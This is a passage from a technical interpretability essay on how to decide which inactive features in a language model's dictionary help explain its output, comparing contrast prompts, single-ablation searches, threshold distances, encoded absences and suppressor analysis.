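This is true whether or not the inactivity was a cause, so we could call every such feature a cause of the error, or none of them, without contradicting the condition.

Changing the norm to "be active whenever this would prevent an error" removes the circularity, because we can intervene to test whether activating a feature would prevent the error. But every inactive feature that passes the counterfactual test then also violates the norm, so the second clause excludes nothing. The profligacy problem returns, and the gardening feature counts as a cause just as much as the feature for harmful requests.

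A usable norm has to describe when a feature should be active without mentioning how its activity would affect the output being explained. "Be active on requests for help with hurting someone" meets this requirement, because people can judge whether a request fits that description before looking at the features. They can then check separately whether the feature was active and whether activating it would have changed the reply. The norm is informative because either result could count against citing the feature.

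## Finding the features that could easily have been active

Even with a norm such as "be active on requests for help with hurting someone", researchers still have to find which of 30 million features it applies to. They can narrow the search by looking for features that came close to being active, on the assumption that an alternative matters only if it could easily have happened. The available methods differ in what they count as close.

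### Contrast prompts

Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features in the "can't answer" circuit by pairing prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about invented ones, such as Michael Batkin. They kept the features active on at least one prompt in each pair. If a feature is active only on the Batkin prompt, its inactivity on the Jordan prompt is a candidate explanation for the model's answer about Jordan.

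The paired prompt limits the candidate features and supplies an activation value for each, as with the prompts about France and Italy, but the list can still be long. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between 2.5% and 7.3% of all dictionary features had different activations on the paired inputs, including some that were active on both.

The choice of partner also determines which absences a researcher finds. Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answers "Basketball". The table shows some features that are inactive on this prompt but active on a partner. "Push" is how far one unit of the feature moves the output towards the partner's answer, and all the numbers are invented:

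| Partner prompt | Feature active on the partner | Activation there | Push | Lead of "Basketball" | Output after copying the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Can't answer" | 4 | 1 | 3 | Apology |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Unfamiliar names | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | Basketball |
| Serena Williams's sport | Tennis | 5 | 0.9 | 4 | Tennis |
| Jordan's sport in 1994 | Baseball | 5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | Baseball |

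Which inactive feature to cite depends on the partner prompt. It is the "can't answer" feature when the partner is the Batkin prompt, the tennis feature when it is the Williams prompt, and the baseball feature when it is the question about 1994, when Jordan was playing minor-league baseball. If the tennis feature is also inactive on the Batkin prompt, a researcher who uses only that partner will never consider it.

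Choosing a partner prompt limits the reference class to two prompts, the original and its partner. Each candidate feature is active on one and inactive on the other, so its inactivity is no more typical than its activity. A feature that is inactive on both is excluded, however often it is active on other prompts.

When only two prompts are compared, some differences in which features are active will be accidental. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically turned off 20–60% of the features that had been active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so few of these absences can reflect a change in what the noun means. If the features active on names are equally unstable, comparing Jordan with Batkin will produce many absences that have nothing to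 do with fame.

Using several partners of the same kind would remove many of these accidents. If a feature is active at random on 30% of names, the chance that it is active on all five of five invented names is about 1 in 400, whereas a "can't answer" feature should be active on nearly all invented names.

The partners should also differ from the original prompt only in the respect we are asking about. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares the internal states of Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, on real and invented names. Relative to a prompt with no name, real names added facts, such as alternating current for Tesla, while invented names added only fragments of the names. The average relative difference between states was 0.98 between a real and an invented name and 0.70 between two real names. Real and invented names also differed more in length than pairs of real names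 did, which may explain part of this gap, so the researchers also compared names with the same number of tokens.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) tests the choice of contrast more directly, by changing only the contrast prompts in a search for circuits in Gemma 2 2B. On a toxicity task, using general web text as the contrast gave a new circuit, and only 7% of the connections in either this circuit or the original were in both. The steering vectors built from the two circuits were still fairly similar and had similar effects. On a sycophancy task, the search failed completely when the contrast text lacked the multiple-choice format of the original prompts. The low overlap matters more for explanation, which has to name particular features, than for steering, where similar effects may be enough.

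*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) provides more reassuring evidence from ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, by studying how it recognises repeated segments. Different ways of constructing the contrast sequence led to circuits with a shared core of components, although some circuits were larger. However, all these contrasts served the same question, whereas comparing Jordan with Batkin addresses a different question from comparing Jordan with Williams.

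### One ablation away

To choose a partner, researchers need some idea of what might have been different. Ameisen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that researchers could avoid this requirement by removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features become active. Such a feature is "one ablation away" from being active. On this approach, the relevant alternatives are those produced by deleting one active feature from the actual run.

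The linear equations for a cross-layer transcoder show when this happens. Let $\theta_t$ be the threshold that feature $t$'s score must exceed for the feature to be active. Removing an active feature $s$ takes away its contribution $z_s w_{s\to t}$, which is negative if $s$ suppresses $t$. If nothing else changes, $t$ becomes active when

$$-z_s w_{s\to t}>\theta_t-\text{score}_t$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the feature's score to its threshold. An inactive feature is one ablation away if at least one suppressor lowers its score by more than this distance. The inequality covers only the direct connection, but removing $s$ can also change other features that affect $t$.

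The search looks feasible. A ten-token prompt with 300 active features per position would need 3,000 ablations, while switching on every inactive feature at every position would take about 300 million trials. But no published study appears to have done this search on a language model. The closest study is *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models of gene activity in individual cells. The researchers removed one feature at a time and measured how every feature in later layers responded across 200 cells. They kept a connection if the average effect was above half a standard deviation and had the same direction in more than 70% of cells. This criterion does not distinguish an inactive feature that becomes active from an active feature that becomes stronger.

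TopK dictionaries would complicate the search, because whenever an ablation pushes a later feature out of the top $k$, another has to replace it. Some features would therefore become active only because others had dropped out.

If ablating its suppressor makes a feature active, researchers must still test whether the feature affects the output. They can run the original prompt with the feature set to the activation it reached under ablation and see whether the output changes.

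### Two kinds of closeness

In *Omissions as Possibilities* (2014), Bernstein treats an omission as a relation between what happened and a possible event that did not. How close that possibility is to what happened can then help separate the gardener from the Queen. A small change would have been enough for the gardener to water the plant instead of napping, but much more would have had to be different for the Queen to water it.

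For features, a natural measure of closeness is the distance between the score and the threshold. But this measure can disagree with the single-ablation test. Take four inactive features with a threshold of zero:

| Feature | Input without suppressors | Suppression | Score | Distance to threshold | Score without the strongest suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.1 | None | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
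| Q | 4 | 9 from one feature | −5 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 5 from each of two features | −6 | 6 | −1 |
| S | −3 | None | −3 | 3 | −3 |

P is by far the closest to its threshold, but ablating suppressors cannot activate it. Q is the only feature that a single ablation can activate, even though it is further from its threshold than P or S.

Distance to the threshold is a flawed measure of how easily a feature could have been active. If we multiply a ReLU feature's encoder vector and constant by 10 and divide its decoder vector by 10, the dictionary reconstructs every state exactly as before, but the distance is 10 times larger. Many dictionaries prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors. Even then, one unit of score may be a small change for one feature and a large change for another. We could divide the distance by how much the feature's score usually varies, but we would again have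 to choose a reference class to define "usually".

Small distances to the threshold may also be very common. Bolik and colleagues examined features that had been active in an earlier layer but became inactive on the noun after they added an adjective. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of these features had scores near zero, and few had strongly negative scores. They conclude that such features mostly lose their support rather than being actively suppressed. An ordinary adjective can therefore leave many features just below their thresholds, so being close to the threshold does little to distinguish any one of them.

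A near miss might also have had little effect on the output if it had been active. If P's score rose by 0.2, its activation would be only 0.1. Without its suppressor, Q's activation would be 4, which is much more likely to change the next word. This is a reason to measure closeness by ablations rather than scores, at least for ReLU features.

### Two suppressors of one feature

Feature R shows how the single-ablation test can fail. Without its suppressors, it would have an activation of 4. Each suppressor is strong enough to keep it inactive alone, so removing either one has no visible effect. In general, if a feature with a threshold of zero receives a positive input $p$ and two suppressors subtract $n_1$ and $n_2$, neither ablation activates it when

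$$p\le n_1\quad\text{and}\quad p\le n_2$$

This is the same redundancy that defeats the simple counterfactual test when two features each do enough to keep "Paris" ahead.

The "can't answer" circuit, which prompted the proposal, may have this structure, because known-entity and known-answer features both suppress it. On a prompt about someone very famous, either kind might be enough on its own.

The test can still work if both suppressors are active only because an earlier feature detects Michael Jordan, since removing that feature switches both of them off. It fails when the suppressors have separate causes, or when several features detect Jordan and any one of them is enough to keep the suppressors active.

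Feature splitting makes failure more likely. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces Q's suppressor with three features that each subtract 3 from Q's score. Removing one of them raises the score only from −5 to −2, so Q stays inactive. A single ablation could activate Q in the smaller dictionary but not in the larger one, though the network has not changed.

Researchers could remove pairs of features, but 3,000 active features form about 4.5 million pairs, and some inactive features may have three or more suppressors. Removing every suppressor of a feature at once would avoid this search, but it would make almost any inactive feature seem suppressed. Suppose an irrelevant feature receives a tiny contribution from each of the 3,000 active features, and these contributions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. They nearly cancel, so the total is usually between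 −1 and 1. If we delete all the negative ones, the positive ones add up to about 12, three times the activation that R would reach.

A compromise is to remove groups of features that do the same job, but forming these groups by hand again requires some idea of what to look for. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping for ordinary MLP neurons, putting neurons together if they respond to the same parts of the input and have similar effects on the output. With such groups, researchers could look for features that become active when a single group is removed, but the results would depend on how many groups they chose.

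### Concepts missing from the input

The methods so far start with inactive features. Another approach is to start with what is missing from the input. Hesse and colleagues define an *encoded absence* by comparing a neuron's activation with and without a concept. Let $C$ be 1 if the concept is in the input and 0 if it is not. Neuron $j$ encodes the concept's absence in the context of input $x$ if

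$$f_j(x,\,C=1)<f_j(x,\,C=0)$$

A neuron can respond to the absence of a concept if it has a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive input from something else. The neuron is then active when the other input is present and the concept is missing.

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input raised or lowered an output, so they usually miss absences that affect the output. A classifier might recognise Irish setters partly by the lack of a spaniel's snout, but a photo of an Irish setter has no spaniel's snout for the method to score. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on images of other classes. When a spaniel's snout appears in one of these images, a negative attribution shows that it counts against "Irish setter". The researchers also search for the image patches that activate a neuron least.

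A test of whether these patches suppress neurons used the 100 images that most activated each neuron or channel in a network's final layer, with a patch pasted into a random corner of each image. In VGG19, an image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. The pattern was similar in ResNet-50, where the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where they were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24.

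A second experiment shows that missing concepts can matter for the output. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. The usual remedy is to penalise the classifier during training for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. They added a penalty for using the missing patch as evidence that a lesion is malignant:

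| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for using the patch's presence | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty for using its presence or absence | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The accuracies are averages over benign and malignant lesions. On images without patches, training with the combined penalty matched the 0.81 accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. The low accuracy when the patches were moved to malignant lesions suggests some of the bias remained.

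The same procedure could help to find absent features in a language model. To explain the answer "Paris", researchers would compute the attribution for "Paris" on prompts with other answers and look for features that count against it. The ones that are inactive on the original prompt become candidates. This is a contrast method that compares the original prompt with many others in the dataset. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes to use as alternatives, but for a language model researchers would have to decide which prompts to include.

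In the examples Hesse and colleagues studied, channels that were important for one class often encoded the absence of concepts from similar classes. For example, a channel for Border Collies was less active when it detected parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed. If this is common, a network's negative connections may help to show which alternative classes are relevant. The evidence so far is a qualitative study of selected channels.

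Interest in missing concepts goes back to at least 2018, when Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced *pertinent negatives*, small additions to an input that would change its classification and so must be absent for the classification to stand. On images of handwritten digits, they could treat a black pixel as an absence of ink. Hesse and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for photographs, where black can be part of an object. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) instead looks for images that excite and inhibit the same feature at once, and separates the parts responsible for each.

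### Suppressors in attribution graphs

Recent work on attribution graphs has also found features that suppress others. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. Each graph explains the score of one chosen feature rather than its activation. It can therefore show what is keeping an inactive feature from activating, but researchers still have to choose that feature first.

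In the graph of a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative connections. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they changed the model's features on prompts that asked for a dog, and people labelled the resulting images without knowing which intervention had produced them:

| Intervention on dog prompts | Images with a cat |
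|---|---|
| Reverse the suppressor's contribution | 0 of 36 |
| Suppress dog features | 1 of 36 |
| Both, at lower strengths | 13 of 36 |

Reversing the suppressor's contribution is a stronger change than removing it, because reversal turns a negative push on the cat feature into a positive one. Reversing it still never produced a cat, because other features still represented the dog. The combined intervention worked in about a third of cases, though Mazur and colleagues note that it differed from the others in both strength and the features it changed.

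Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found an inhibitory group of neurons that their system labelled "not[southern capitals]". Removing the group raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, so the group had been suppressing the correct answer, but "Austin" was by far the most likely answer even with the group active. Finding an active suppressor therefore does not show that it kept anything inactive or changed the output.

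### Does an absence have to involve suppression?

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, distinguish inactive features that the input does not excite from those that it excites but other features suppress. This suggests the rule that an absence should be cited if and only if the feature is being suppressed. The rule would include the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt and exclude a programming feature that nothing excites. It would also include the suppressed "Rome" feature on the prompt about a holiday in Italy, which the rule about defaults left out.

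Suppressing a feature is not enough to make its inactivity a cause. The feature may have no effect on the output even at the activation it would reach without its suppressors. Some suppression is also routine. If features for English text suppress features for French on every English prompt, we would rarely cite the inactivity of the French features when explaining an English answer. We need a reference class to separate routine suppression from unusual suppression.

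Suppression is not necessary either. On the Batkin prompt, the known-answer features were inactive, presumably because nothing about an invented name excites them. Raising their activity made the model name a sport instead of apologising, so their inactivity helps to explain the apology. A single-ablation search would probably miss these features, because they have no suppressor to remove, but a comparison with the Jordan prompt would find them. Similarly, if the skin-lesion classifier had a unit for colourful patches, that unit would be inactive on a lesion without a patch because nothing would excite it. Its inactivity could still be part of the reason for a verdict of "malignant".

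Someone who wants to keep the rule could reply that the features active on the Batkin prompt, including the "can't answer" features, already explain the apology. This reasonably explains how the model arrived at the apology, but it explains less fully why the model apologised for Batkin and not for Jordan, because the known-answer features are part of that difference.

Suppression is most useful for explaining how an active feature affects the output. In the earlier example of features A and B, switching A off changed the output only if B was free to become active. Researchers can test a real suppressor the same way by removing it twice, once with the suppressed feature free to respond and once with that feature held at zero. If the output changes only in the first case, any explanation of how the suppressor works must include the inactive feature. None of the four interventions that Mazur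 and colleagues ran on cats and dogs included the second removal, so they do not show whether the cats appeared because the cat feature had become active.
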